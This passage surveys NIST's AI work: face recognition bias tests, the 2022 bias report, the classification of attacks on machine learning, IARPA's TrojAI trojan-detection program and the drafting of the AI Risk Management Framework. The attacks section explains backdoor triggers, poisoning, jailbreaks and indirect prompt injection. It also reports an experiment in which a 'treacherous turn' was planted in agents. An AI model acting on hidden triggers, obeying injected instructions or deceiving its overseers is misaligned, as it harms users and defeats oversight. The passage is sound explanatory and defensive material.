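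Explanation accuracy is much harder to achieve. A language model generates its reason in the same way as any other text, and that process doesn't guarantee that the reason describes how the model reached its answer. Phillips and colleagues describe a similar problem in people. In studies of "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. A chatbot's reason can be just as convincing and just as wrong, so it has the same problem as the bank's letter but is more persuasive.

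Testers can partly check a language model's stated reasons without understanding its weights. If the model recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's debts, they can lower the debts and ask again. They can then restore the debts and change an unmentioned detail, such as the postcode. If only the postcode changes the answer, the stated reason was misleading. Passing these tests shows that the reason held up under the changes the testers tried, but doesn't prove that it was true.

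Knowledge limits are difficult for another reason. A bird classifier has an obvious domain, but a general-purpose model is supposed to handle almost any question, so "outside its domain" means little. That leaves the model's confidence as the guide to its limits, and a chatbot's written statement that it is sure may also be wrong.

In 2025, researchers were still working out how to measure explainability and interpretability. Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025) that people often conflated the two, and they set out to develop psychometric evaluations of both. Psychometric methods measure people's responses, so they could help show whether users understand a chatbot's reasons. But a persuasive false reason might also score well, so evaluators would need to test the model itself too.

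## From measuring bias in face recognition to a general account of AI bias, 2019 to 2022

NIST's work on bias began with a very large test, unlike its reports on explanation and trust, which contain no tests. On December 19, 2019, the agency published results on how often face recognition algorithms make mistakes with people of different races, ages and sexes. Critics and sellers of the technology, Congress and the border agency all used the results. In March 2022, NIST published a report on bias in all kinds of AI, which draws on other people's research and contains no new measurements.

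### How the face recognition test worked

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and included American mugshots, visa photos, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits and pictures of travelers at the border. The border pictures are lower quality because officers have little time to take them. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other sets, the team used country of birth as a rough substitute and chose 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

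A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and gives the pair a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system declares a match if the score reaches it. It can make two kinds of mistake:

- A *false positive* is a match between photographs of two different people. The false positive rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold.
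- A *false negative* is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. The false negative rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold.

A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more false negatives. Most operators use one threshold for everybody, and Grother and colleagues criticized earlier studies for ignoring this. An airport might pick a threshold at which the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of Polish men but one in 1,000 pairs of Kenyan men. A researcher who gave each group its own threshold to equalize their false positive rates would miss this hundredfold difference.

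The team tested two tasks. *One-to-one* matching checks whether a person is who they claim to be, for example at a passport gate. A false negative usually means the traveler has to try again, while a false positive lets an impostor through. *One-to-many* matching searches a database for anyone who resembles the person in the photograph, and a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion.

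### What the team found

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. The table shows the main patterns in one-to-one matching, though not every algorithm followed them.

| Error and photographs | Higher rates among | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, immigration applications | West Africans, East Africans and East Asians | Eastern Europeans |
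| False positives, US mugshots | American Indians (highest), African Americans and Asians | White people |
| False positives, most sets | Women (2 to 5 times the rate) | Men |
| False positives, by age | Children and the elderly | Middle-aged adults |
| False negatives, US mugshots | Asians and American Indians | Black and white people |
| False negatives, border pictures | People born in Africa and the Caribbean | People born elsewhere |

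Grother and colleagues refused to average these results across algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A customer normally uses only one algorithm, so the exceptions matter. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. In NIST's announcement, Grother called this an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help, but the team had not investigated the causes.

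For one-to-many matching, NIST used 1.6 million FBI mugshots. Many algorithms produced more false positives for Black women, commonly about ten times as many. Large searches make such differences serious because each search involves so many comparisons. As a first approximation:

false positive rate per comparison = false positive rate per search ÷ number of people in the database

To limit false alarms to 1% of searches in a database of a million people, an algorithm must make no more than one wrong match per 100 million comparisons. If it raises ten times as many false alarms for Black women, it will wrongly flag about one in ten Black women who are searched for but are not in the database.

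However, the team could not detect such a difference in some algorithms, including one from Idemia, which had publicly explained how it achieved this. NEC-3, another of the exceptions, was on many measures the most accurate algorithm NIST had evaluated, so developers didn't have to accept unequal false positive rates to achieve high accuracy.

Police investigators often set the threshold to zero instead, receive perhaps the 50 most similar faces and decide for themselves whether one is right. Every search then returns the same number of candidates, so differences in the algorithm's false positive rate no longer matter, and the result depends on the investigator. Grother and colleagues cited evidence that people often judge these candidates badly, but they left human review out of their study.

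### How people used the results

The findings did not settle the dispute over face recognition, as the Los Angeles Times (2019) had predicted on the day of publication. World Privacy Forum's *NIST report documents undeniable demographic effects in face recognition systems* (2019) called on the industry to do more. The advocacy site Privacy SOS cited the findings to argue for a pause in government use. A month later, *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, used the same data to argue that the best algorithms had "vanishingly small" differences in their error rates.

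Both sides had evidence, because the critics were looking at most of the algorithms and ITIF at the best ones. ITIF's point should reassure an agency that buys one of the best algorithms and tests it on the agency's own photographs, but it doesn't help a traveler whose face is processed by a worse one.

Much of the debate over bias in face recognition rested on two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which found that software did poorly at guessing the gender of Black women from a single photograph. In the NIST report, Grother and colleagues complained that people had confused guessing gender with recognizing a person, but they still called the MIT studies a cautionary tale. Joy Buolamwini, who led those studies, called NIST's report "a sobering reminder", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*.

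Bennie Thompson, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether it should stop using such algorithms, ExecutiveGov reported. At a committee hearing on February 6, 2020, John Wagner of Customs and Border Protection said his agency agreed with NIST's findings, according to MeriTalk. He also said the agency was using an early version of NEC's software and planned to switch to NEC-3, VentureBeat reported. NIST could not order the agency to change anything, but its results gave legislators specific questions to ask and helped the agency defend its choice of supplier.

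The results could not establish how large a difference was acceptable. Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had ever formally set such a limit for any use of biometrics, and they didn't propose one. Charles Romine, who ran NIST's information technology laboratory, had told the same committee in July 2019 that performance would probably never be identical for every group. "We want to know just exactly how much the difference is," Romine said, according to Nextgov's *Experts Tell Congress Facial Recognition’s Bias Problem May Be Here to Stay* (2019).

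### Why developers took part

No law required developers to submit their algorithms, but a good result was valuable. The trade press followed the rankings closely, and government customers such as the border agency followed them too. Biometric Update's *New algorithm pushes into biometric accuracy leaders in latest NIST FRVT* reported that the Chinese company Deep Glint had kept its top place and that another Chinese entrant had joined the leaders. The tests could also make the whole industry look good, as when NIST reported in 2018 that face recognition software had become 20 times better at searching databases in four years.

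Several features made the results credible:

- The photographs came from government files, so developers could not train their algorithms on the test questions.
- NIST ran every algorithm as submitted and scored all of them in the same way. Developers had no chance to adjust their software to the photographs.
- Developers agreed in advance to let NIST publish their results. The 2019 report came with more than 1,200 pages of charts covering good and bad algorithms alike.
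- NIST listed only two algorithms per developer in its regular one-to-one reports, according to NIST (2020). This kept companies from filling the rankings with slight variations.

NIST's test was voluntary, and Amazon, which marketed face-scanning software to American police, did not take part. Amazon said that its cloud-based product didn't work with NIST's procedures. NIST tested prototypes rather than finished products with their cameras and operators, and it used no surveillance video.

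NIST had been giving developers data on demographic differences in one-to-one matching since 2017, hoping they would reduce those differences. But Grother and colleagues acknowledged that a prime incentive for developers was to lower false negatives overall, while the largest differences between groups were in false positives. They planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that would push developers to equalize false positive rates across groups.

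### Three categories of bias

Grother's team had left out the person who reviews the candidate list and the institution that decides to search. In June 2021, NIST published a draft report that included both. NIST took comments until September 10 and released the final version, Special Publication 1270, in March 2022.

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) treats AI as *socio-technical*, meaning that its effects depend on the people and organizations around it as well as on the software. According to FedScoop, this was the first NIST document to do so consistently. In NIST's announcement, Schwartz described the emphasis on social context as the main change from the draft and said many commenters had stressed the point.

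The report divides bias into three categories:

- *Systemic bias* comes from institutions whose rules and habits favor some social groups over others, even if nobody intends it.
- *Statistical and computational bias* is systematic error in the data or the algorithm, for example because a sample doesn't represent the population.
- *Human bias* is systematic error in people's thinking, such as relying too much on a computer's answer.

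Schwartz and colleagues argue that organizations rely too heavily on technical remedies, which mostly address statistical bias. A common remedy is to delete race and sex from the data, but a zip code can reveal a person's race and a browsing history can reveal their gender. Better sampling doesn't always help either. One health care model used patients' past medical costs to predict their future needs. People with poor access to care had spent less, so the model severely underestimated the needs of African Americans, and more data of the same kind would have repeated the mistake.

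Sometimes software produces biased results even though its code contains nothing suspicious. Researchers ran an advertisement for careers in science and engineering that was meant to be gender-neutral, and at least 20% more men than women saw it. Someone inspecting the code would probably have found only an instruction to minimize costs, but advertisers pay more to reach women because women make more household purchases, so the software showed the advertisement to more men.

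A developer also can't satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once. *Calibration* requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, 70% of the applicants who score 70 in each group would do well in the job. *Balance* requires applicants who would do well to have the same average score in every group, and likewise for those who would do badly. A system can meet both requirements only in special cases, such as when its predictions are perfect or the groups have equal success rates. Someone therefore has to judge, rather than calculate, which kind of fairness matters more.

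### The categories in a hiring system

Suppose a retailer uses AI to score job applicants on their address, work history and recorded video interview, and a recruiter then invites the people with the highest scores.

The system gives points for living near the store because employees with long commutes quit more often. If past housing discrimination has kept a minority group in distant neighborhoods, its members lose points, which is systemic bias. The video score may have statistical bias. Schwartz and colleagues describe an investigation by the German public radio outlet BR24 into a real product of this kind, which scored candidates higher when they wore glasses or had a bookshelf behind them. Human bias enters when the recruiter treats the score as objective, or accepts it only when it confirms a stereotype.

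American employment law already has a rough test for unequal results. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the retailer invites 100 of 500 men and 70 of 500 women, the rates are 20% and 14%. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the system fails the test. If the retailer adjusts the system and invites 85 women, the figure rises to 85% and the system passes.

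But an applicant with a speech impairment may get a low video score for reasons unrelated to the job. Disability law protects that applicant as an individual, so the employer can break the law even if disabled applicants do well on average, and the four-fifths test would not reveal the problem.

Schwartz and colleagues' guidance on *datasets* would have the retailer document the limits of its records and ask whether they suit the purpose, instead of simply using the data it has. Their guidance on *testing* calls for checking results separately for each group, under realistic conditions, and for further checks once the system is in use. The retailer would also need to show that the video score measures suitability for the job, and abandon the score if it doesn't. Developers can correct for bias before, during or after training, but corrections that use race or sex may be legally risky in employment.

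On *human factors*, Schwartz and colleagues reject the common assumption that a human reviewer will catch the system's mistakes. The recruiter had no part in designing the system and may have no training in overseeing it. Schwartz and colleagues recommend repeated impact assessments, a way for people to appeal, consultation with those affected, and diverse development teams. In 2025, the government told NIST to remove diversity language.

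### Description and measurement

A natural objection is that NIST had moved from measuring bias to only describing it. The 2019 report lets a border agency look up how often a particular algorithm confuses two women from the same country. The glossary in the 2022 report defines about fifty kinds of bias but gives no procedure for measuring how much of each a system has. The retailer would struggle to prove that it had followed the advice, as would a regulator trying to turn it into a rule. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to develop ways to measure socio-technical factors. Experts also told FedScoop that the government needed more research on human and social sources of bias before it could set a standard.

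But accurate error rates can leave out some harms. In an article from the privacy association IAPP, Buolamwini objected that NIST's tests measured technical performance "in aggregate" and gave no insight into effects on different groups. The 2019 results by race, age and sex address part of that objection. Buolamwini added that social scientists also ask about consent, abuse and discriminatory use, which error rates don't measure. If the police used an algorithm that was equally accurate for every group to watch only one neighborhood, NIST's tests wouldn't detect the problem. Grother said NIST aims to evaluate "the technical response of algorithms" to particular kinds of images.

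Buolamwini's argument is a good reason for NIST to study more than algorithms, but NIST still needs tests. Human bias is often measurable. A tester could give recruiters identical applications with different AI scores and count how often the score changes their decision. Grother and colleagues had already described human review as a matter for experimental psychology and cited a study in which the order of candidates affected fingerprint examiners' mistakes. Systemic bias is harder to test, because the tester needs to know how an institution came to treat groups differently and what a fair result would look like.

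NIST planned to combine the two approaches. In November 2022, NIST (2022) described a project to test AI for bias in the setting where people use it, beginning with a proof of concept for credit decisions. The project would use Dioptra, NIST's platform for testing machine learning models. Less than three months later, NIST included the three categories in the AI RMF, but the passage on fairness, reproduced in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), gives no metric for any of them.

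## The classification of attacks on machine learning, 2019 to 2025

Besides unintended failures, such as face recognition algorithms' higher error rates for some groups, NIST studied failures that somebody causes on purpose, a field that researchers call *adversarial machine learning*. NIST's work in this field began in October 2019 with a draft that named and sorted the possible attacks. From 2020, NIST also helped an intelligence research agency test software that searches AI models for hidden behavior. Of NIST's AI work before 2023, this came closest to the model testing that the AI Safety Institute later took on.

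### Three ways to attack a classifier

Suppose that a packing plant uses an image classifier to sort photographs of fruit into apples and pears. There are three broad kinds of attack on it:

- In an *evasion* attack, someone changes an input so that the finished model gets it wrong. A slightly altered picture of an apple might look the same to a person, but the model answers "pear".
- In a *poisoning* attack, someone tampers with the training data or with the model itself. If enough pictures of apples carry the label "pear" during training, the model learns the mistake.
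- In a *privacy* attack, someone questions the finished model to learn what its owner wants to keep secret, such as how it works or whether a particular photograph was in the training data.

A *backdoor*, or *trojan*, usually results from poisoning and is hard to notice. The plant's model might sort every ordinary apple correctly but answer "pear" when an apple has a blue sticker, which is the *trigger*. Tests on normal photographs would not reveal the problem, because none of the apples in them has a blue sticker.

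### Names before standards

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) drew on more than a dozen earlier surveys of the field. Tabassi's four co-authors worked at the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the government. The team divided the subject into attacks, defenses and consequences to match the threats, vulnerabilities and impacts in NIST's general guide to risk assessment.

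Earlier surveys had mostly treated consequences as whatever the attacker intended. Tabassi and colleagues classified them separately because the outcome also depends on the defenses. An attacker may want a model to call an apple a pear but only manage to lower its confidence in the right answer. The main consequences are violations of integrity (wrong answers), availability (a model too slow or unreliable to use) and confidentiality (leaked information).

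Researchers used several terms for the same kind of attack. A poisoning attack was also called "causative," and a "black-box" attack, in which the attacker has no inside knowledge of the model, was also called "zero-knowledge." If a standard required products to resist poisoning, a buyer and a seller could disagree about what that covered. Tabassi and colleagues therefore wanted a common language that could inform later standards. They didn't estimate how likely or harmful any attack was, since they expected this to depend on the application. A company could use the draft as a checklist of threats, but not to decide which ones to spend money on.

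NIST took more than four years to finish its classification of attacks on machine learning. The comment period for the first draft closed in December 2019, and a year later NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, was still reviewing the comments. On March 8, 2023, NIST withdrew that draft and replaced it with a new one, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). NIST published the final version on January 4, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert.

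By then, usage had changed. The 2019 draft treats a privacy violation as one kind of confidentiality violation, while the latest edition uses "privacy" as the heading for both. A standard that had copied the 2019 terms would already need revising, so waiting had some merit, but people who wanted an official vocabulary had only a draft.

### How TrojAI tested the detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI program in 2019 and started it in 2020. Organizations often use models that somebody else has trained and can rarely check the training data. IARPA wanted software that could examine a finished model and determine whether it contained a trojan. It paid research teams to write these detectors and relied on NIST, among others, to test them.

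*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the program's closing report. The program's managers, evaluators and research teams helped write it, so they were partly judging their own work, but they are frank about what failed.

The evaluators trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with trojans. In each round, they published some models so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept others secret at NIST, because researchers could have examined published test models by hand and IARPA wanted an automatic method. Teams sent in their software, and NIST ran it offline on the secret models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. In most rounds, NIST held back another set of models to check whether a team had merely adapted its detector to the test.

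Early rounds included many example models. The first, in June 2020, had 1,000 published models. Some later rounds included only one clean model and one with a trojan, which is closer to what a real buyer would have.

### What the scores measured

At first, the main score was *cross-entropy*. A detector estimated the probability that each model contained a trojan, and the penalty was the negative natural logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the correct answer. For a model that did contain a trojan, the penalty was 0.01 for an estimate of 0.99, 0.51 for an estimate of 0.6 and 4.6 for an estimate of 0.01.

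This score penalized detectors for correct but unsure answers, and severely for confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers, which didn't help them find trojans. The program later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen model with a trojan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

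In the last year, some rounds asked teams to remove trojans instead of finding them. The evaluators scored these repairs by *fidelity*:

fidelity = share of the trigger's success removed × share of the model's accuracy kept

Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time before the repair and 18% afterwards, while the model's accuracy on normal inputs falls from 95% to 76%. The repair has removed 80% of the trigger's success and kept 80% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.64. Multiplying the two shares prevents a team from scoring well by disabling the trigger at the expense of the model's accuracy.

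### What TrojAI found

Detection worked very well in some rounds. One method looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It scored 0.99 on models that detect malicious software but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures. Methods of this type also got worse as models grew. The main alternative was to work backward from the model to a possible trigger. This took more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition. Neither approach transferred easily from images to language.

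Four teams had perfect scores in one round on language models, but these results need some caution because the secret test contained only 12 models. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. Less reliable triggers may still be useful to an attacker who can try them many times.

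Detectors also raised false alarms about clean models. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". These weaknesses make it harder to separate attacks from unintentional flaws, which Tabassi and colleagues left out of NIST's 2019 classification.

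Repair was harder still. The best method for image classifiers reached a fidelity of at least 0.94, but the best entry for language models on a December 2024 leaderboard reached only 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another entry cut that to about 40%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, about the same as guessing.

While TrojAI was still running, its manager, Reese, said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* that the program was making great strides in proving that AI Trojans were "not an unsolvable problem". Reese and colleagues are less optimistic in the closing report, where they conclude that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. They also describe large language models as a "security crisis" because the number of possible inputs is too large for the older detection methods. TrojAI's models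 had at most 9 billion parameters, and the program did not cover frontier models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

### Generative models and agents

Tabassi and colleagues noted in 2019 that most research concerned image classifiers and similar systems. The final version of the new classification, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), also covered large language models and chatbots. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues updated it in March 2025, with one co-author from the US AI Safety Institute and another from its British counterpart.

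The 2025 edition has separate classifications for predictive AI, such as the fruit sorter, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Poisoning and privacy attacks apply to both. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add the attacker's goal of *misuse enablement*, which means getting around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses of a model. A *jailbreak* is an attack of this type by the model's own user.

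The attacker can also be a third party who hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for a user. This is called *indirect prompt injection*, and the user is often the victim. It is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. A conventional program can keep a customer's letter separate from its code, but a language model receives both the letter and its own instructions as text, so it may follow instructions written in the letter.

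Hidden instructions matter more for *agents*, which are programs that repeatedly call a model and use tools to act on its answers. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction might write a misleading summary, but an agent might leak files or run harmful code. Vassilev and colleagues give agents only a short section and say research on agent security is in its early stages.

### Why the known defenses are weak

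Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that theorists have begun to show limits on how well some common defenses can ever work. Developers mostly adopt a defense because it seems to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat it. The law firm Baker Botts similarly concluded from the 2024 edition that the available defenses lack robust assurances.

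Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting doctored inputs in order to reject them is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a detector doesn't avoid the original problem. A model that resists attacks better may also be less accurate or less fair, and there is usually no mathematically best compromise.

Defenses are also hard to evaluate. Researchers test them under different assumptions, so the results are often impossible to compare. Vassilev and colleagues want the inventors of a defense to try to break it themselves, but this is slow, and many defenses look strong until someone tries a new kind of attack. They add that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could do.

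NIST's most useful advice on attacks is to design systems assuming that the model will sometimes produce malicious output. For example, a company could prevent a model that reads emails from strangers from sending out confidential files. This doesn't require solving the underlying problem, but it makes agents less useful, since much of their appeal is that they can combine such tasks.

As with face recognition, NIST did not say how much failure was acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues left this open because it depends on the use. They also deliberately did not address how an organization should decide whether to develop or use a system that attackers can probably break.

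### Dangers without an attack

TrojAI gave NIST experience that would be useful for testing advanced models. NIST staff had kept test material secret, run other people's software safely and seen how a badly chosen score can distort research. But NIST was testing detectors, and it could score them because the evaluators had planted the trojans and knew the right answers, whereas nobody has such answers for a developer's new model. The evaluators also trained or adapted the test models themselves, so they did not need an AI company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

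In a side experiment, TrojAI's evaluators tested whether AI agents would learn what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which an advanced AI system behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They built simple simulated environments that rewarded such a switch. No agent learned it naturally, but the evaluators could easily plant similar behavior through poisoned training. The systems were very simple, so the negative result is weak evidence about today's models.

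The larger gap was the dangerous capabilities of a model that works as intended, because NIST's classification covers only what an attacker does to a model. If a chatbot gives someone expert help with a weapon because nobody trained it to refuse, there is no attack to classify. The category of misuse enablement comes closest, but it covers only ways around a developer's restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues do not specify which misuses those restrictions should prevent, and refer instead to separate draft guidance from NIST. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed the agency to write guidance on *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws and dangerous capabilities. The institute's own model tests came later. Testers could use the classification to describe how someone got past a model's refusals, but they needed other methods, and experts in fields such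 as biology, to find out how much the model could then help.

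## How the AI Risk Management Framework was written, 2021 to January 2023

By mid-2021, NIST was working on separate reports about explanation, trust, bias and attacks. Congress had asked for one framework to help organizations manage all the risks of AI. NIST took eighteen months to write it and invited comments at every stage. The drafts and many of the comments are public, so readers can compare what people asked for with what NIST wrote next. But the drafts don't credit individual comments, so a match suggests influence without proving it.

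### The timetable

NIST modeled the process on the one it had used for the Cybersecurity Framework. These were the main steps, most of which NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists:

- July 29, 2021: request for information
- October 19–21, 2021: first workshop
- December 13, 2021: concept paper
- March 17, 2022: first draft, with a second workshop on March 29–31
- August 18, 2022: second draft, with a third workshop on October 18–19
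- January 26, 2023: version 1.0

Tabassi said at the start of the process that public involvement could lead to wider adoption, according to Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021). NIST called the process "consensus-driven", but it alone chose which comments to accept.

Before anyone had commented, NIST also said in its request for information (Federal Register, 2021) that the framework should be "non-prescriptive" and offer a catalog of outcomes and approaches, not a set of uniform requirements.

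### From three classes to a list of seven

The request for information named eight characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as accuracy and privacy, and three principles: transparency, fairness and accountability. In NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), which came out four days before the first workshop, the agency sorted these into three classes, largely by how easily someone could measure them:

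- *Technical characteristics* are under the designers' direct control, and standard or automated tests can measure them. Accuracy is an example.
- *Socio-technical characteristics* depend on human judgment. Whether a system is explainable, for instance, depends on what its users understand.
- *Guiding principles* are broad social values, such as fairness, that nobody can measure consistently because they depend on the context.

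This division made sense for a measurement agency because it separated the properties that might have one general test from those that could not. NIST kept it in the first draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), which divided twelve properties among the three classes.

A single fault can belong to all three classes. Suppose a face recognition algorithm produces ten times as many false matches for Black women as for other people. Its error rate is a matter of accuracy, which is technical. The difference between the groups is a matter of managing bias, which is socio-technical. Whether anyone should accept that difference is a matter of fairness, which is a guiding principle. A company that gave each class to a different department might find that none of them dealt with the problem.

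In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), who were affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, called the split between technical and socio-technical risks "problematic". They pointed out that people have to choose the metrics and thresholds in all three classes, although NIST had said so only about the socio-technical one. They also asked why NIST had picked those three principles and left out others, such as the European Union's principle of human agency and oversight. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, wanted clear definitions of "impact" and "harm". Chris McClean of the consulting firm Avanade objected that privacy was an outcome, not a characteristic of a system.

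In the second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the agency dropped the classes and merged the twelve properties into seven characteristics.

| First draft | Class in the first draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability, robustness | Technical | Valid and reliable |
| Resilience or machine learning security | Technical | Secure and resilient |
| Safety | Socio-technical | Safe |
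| Explainability, interpretability | Socio-technical | Explainable and interpretable |
| Privacy | Socio-technical | Privacy-enhanced |
| Managing bias | Socio-technical | Fair and bias is managed |
| Fairness | Guiding principle | Fair and bias is managed |
| Accountability, transparency | Guiding principle | Transparent and accountable |

NIST now wrote that choosing metrics and thresholds took human judgment for the characteristics in general, as the Berkeley researchers had argued. The new list is simpler, and it no longer suggests that engineers can handle accuracy and security alone. But the old classes usefully showed that NIST expected automated tests for robustness and not for fairness, a difference the new list hides by making all seven characteristics look equally measurable.

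In notes on the second draft, McClean still complained that "accountable" describes the people behind a system, not the system itself, and that "privacy-enhanced" sounds like a marketing slogan. NIST kept both terms in the final version.

### What companies and civil society asked for

NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists carmakers, health insurers, app developers, individual researchers and people who preferred to stay anonymous. Several business groups asked for practical help:

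- The US Chamber of Commerce wanted guidance on risks that nobody can measure yet, without limits on innovation.
- BSA, a software industry group, wanted help in identifying the "consequential" systems that companies should assess first.
- ITI, which represents technology companies, wanted closer alignment with the international standard on AI risk management. It also wanted a separate "Respond" function, partly to support the reporting of AI incidents.

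NIST partly met these requests. In the final text, it told organizations to consider ways of tracking risks that they could not yet measure. In the second draft, it advised organizations to deal with the highest risks first, but let them decide which risks those were. It didn't add a "Respond" function, but it published "crosswalks", which match the framework's terms to those of other documents. Between the two drafts, NIST added "pro-innovation" to the framework's stated aims.

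The Berkeley researchers got some of the smaller changes they wanted. They objected to wording that implied each AI system had a single use, because a model such as GPT-3 has many. The final text refers to "intended purposes" and "potentially beneficial uses" in the plural. They also asked NIST to cover harm to society and the environment more clearly, and the final text includes effects on "society, and the planet".

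Civil liberties advocates wanted a more detailed framework. At the launch, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a good start" but said that it would have to become much more specific, IAPP reported. She gave the example of companies that use automated tools to screen job applicants. In the same discussion, Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber of Commerce praised the framework's flexibility and said that small businesses could adopt more of it as they grew, without fear of penalties. Both were partly describing this flexibility, which lets a company fit the guidance to its own business but makes it hard for a rejected applicant to use the guidance to show that the company did something wrong.

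### The sentence on catastrophic risk

The AI Risk Management Framework says that organizations should stop developing and deploying an AI system when catastrophic risks are present. That is striking in voluntary guidance from an agency that had mostly promoted the adoption of AI. NIST arrived at this recommendation in three steps.

The first was NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021). In response to the request for information, Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had described the difficulty of evaluating effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". The concept paper used the same phrase, and much of the surrounding passage is almost identical to Brown's, but NIST softened "catastrophic or even existential risks" to "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks". The paper also mentioned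 the need to ensure the "alignment" of increasingly powerful AI, which means making such systems pursue the goals that people intend. UC Berkeley researchers had also written to NIST about global catastrophic risks, and Englander and Wang (2021) had urged the agency to seek out AI safety researchers.

Elsewhere in the concept paper, NIST listed stopping development as one possible outcome of weighing a system's benefits, costs and risks, but it did not yet connect this specifically to catastrophic risks.

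In the first draft, NIST dropped the passage on catastrophic risks and alignment. It kept the idea of stopping, but said only that an organization should ask whether to design, develop or deploy a system "at all" if the system posed unacceptable risks.

Several groups objected to the missing passage or asked for more on the subject:

- Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to restore the passage. They also wanted it to keep the question about deployment and to encourage organizations more clearly to consider avoiding unacceptable systems altogether.
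- The Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, asked for more emphasis on catastrophic risks in GovAI's *Submission to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. It also proposed adding misuse to the socio-technical characteristics and alignment with human values to the guiding principles.
- The Future of Life Institute raised catastrophic and unacceptable risks again, along with the management of general-purpose systems.

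NIST combined the two ideas in the second draft. It wrote that when harm is imminent or already severe, or when catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization has sufficiently reduced the risks. The final version keeps this sentence with small changes.

The safety researchers probably influenced the sentence, given the timing. NIST went further than Barrett and colleagues, who only wanted organizations to consider avoiding such systems. But the sentence didn't restore the concept paper's point about alignment, and neither misuse nor alignment became one of the seven characteristics.

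The larger weakness is that the sentence gives no test for when it applies. NIST let organizations decide which of their risks were highest, so a developer who sees no catastrophic risk has no reason to stop.

### The guidance NIST was offered

Some of the same researchers tried to supply the missing detail in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). They assumed that NIST might not have the resources to write in-depth guidance on catastrophic risks, so they drafted some for it to use. They kept the pieces small and separate so that NIST could reject one without losing the others.

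Under the guidance, a company would first list the intended uses of its system and the ways people might misuse it. Next, it would look for possible harm to individuals, groups and society, including harm that is unlikely or whose probability it can't estimate. It would then rate each possible impact on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", decide how to respond, and report the main risks to the people concerned.

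The scale comes from NIST's own general guide to risk assessment, which already had a category for "severe or catastrophic" effects. Barrett and colleagues added warning signs that an AI system could cause such effects across society:

- The same failure could occur in several critical sectors at once.
- Small harms or biases could build up across a large population.
- People could put the system to many high-impact uses that its developer did not intend.
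- The system could help to improve the most advanced AI systems, including through code it writes.
- The system could do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal.

This would have made the framework more useful to a company trying to recognize a catastrophic risk, but it would not have worked as a rule for when to stop. A major financial loss counts as a severe or catastrophic effect on NIST's older scale. That is far too low a threshold for halting the development of a technology, so someone would still have had to set a higher one.

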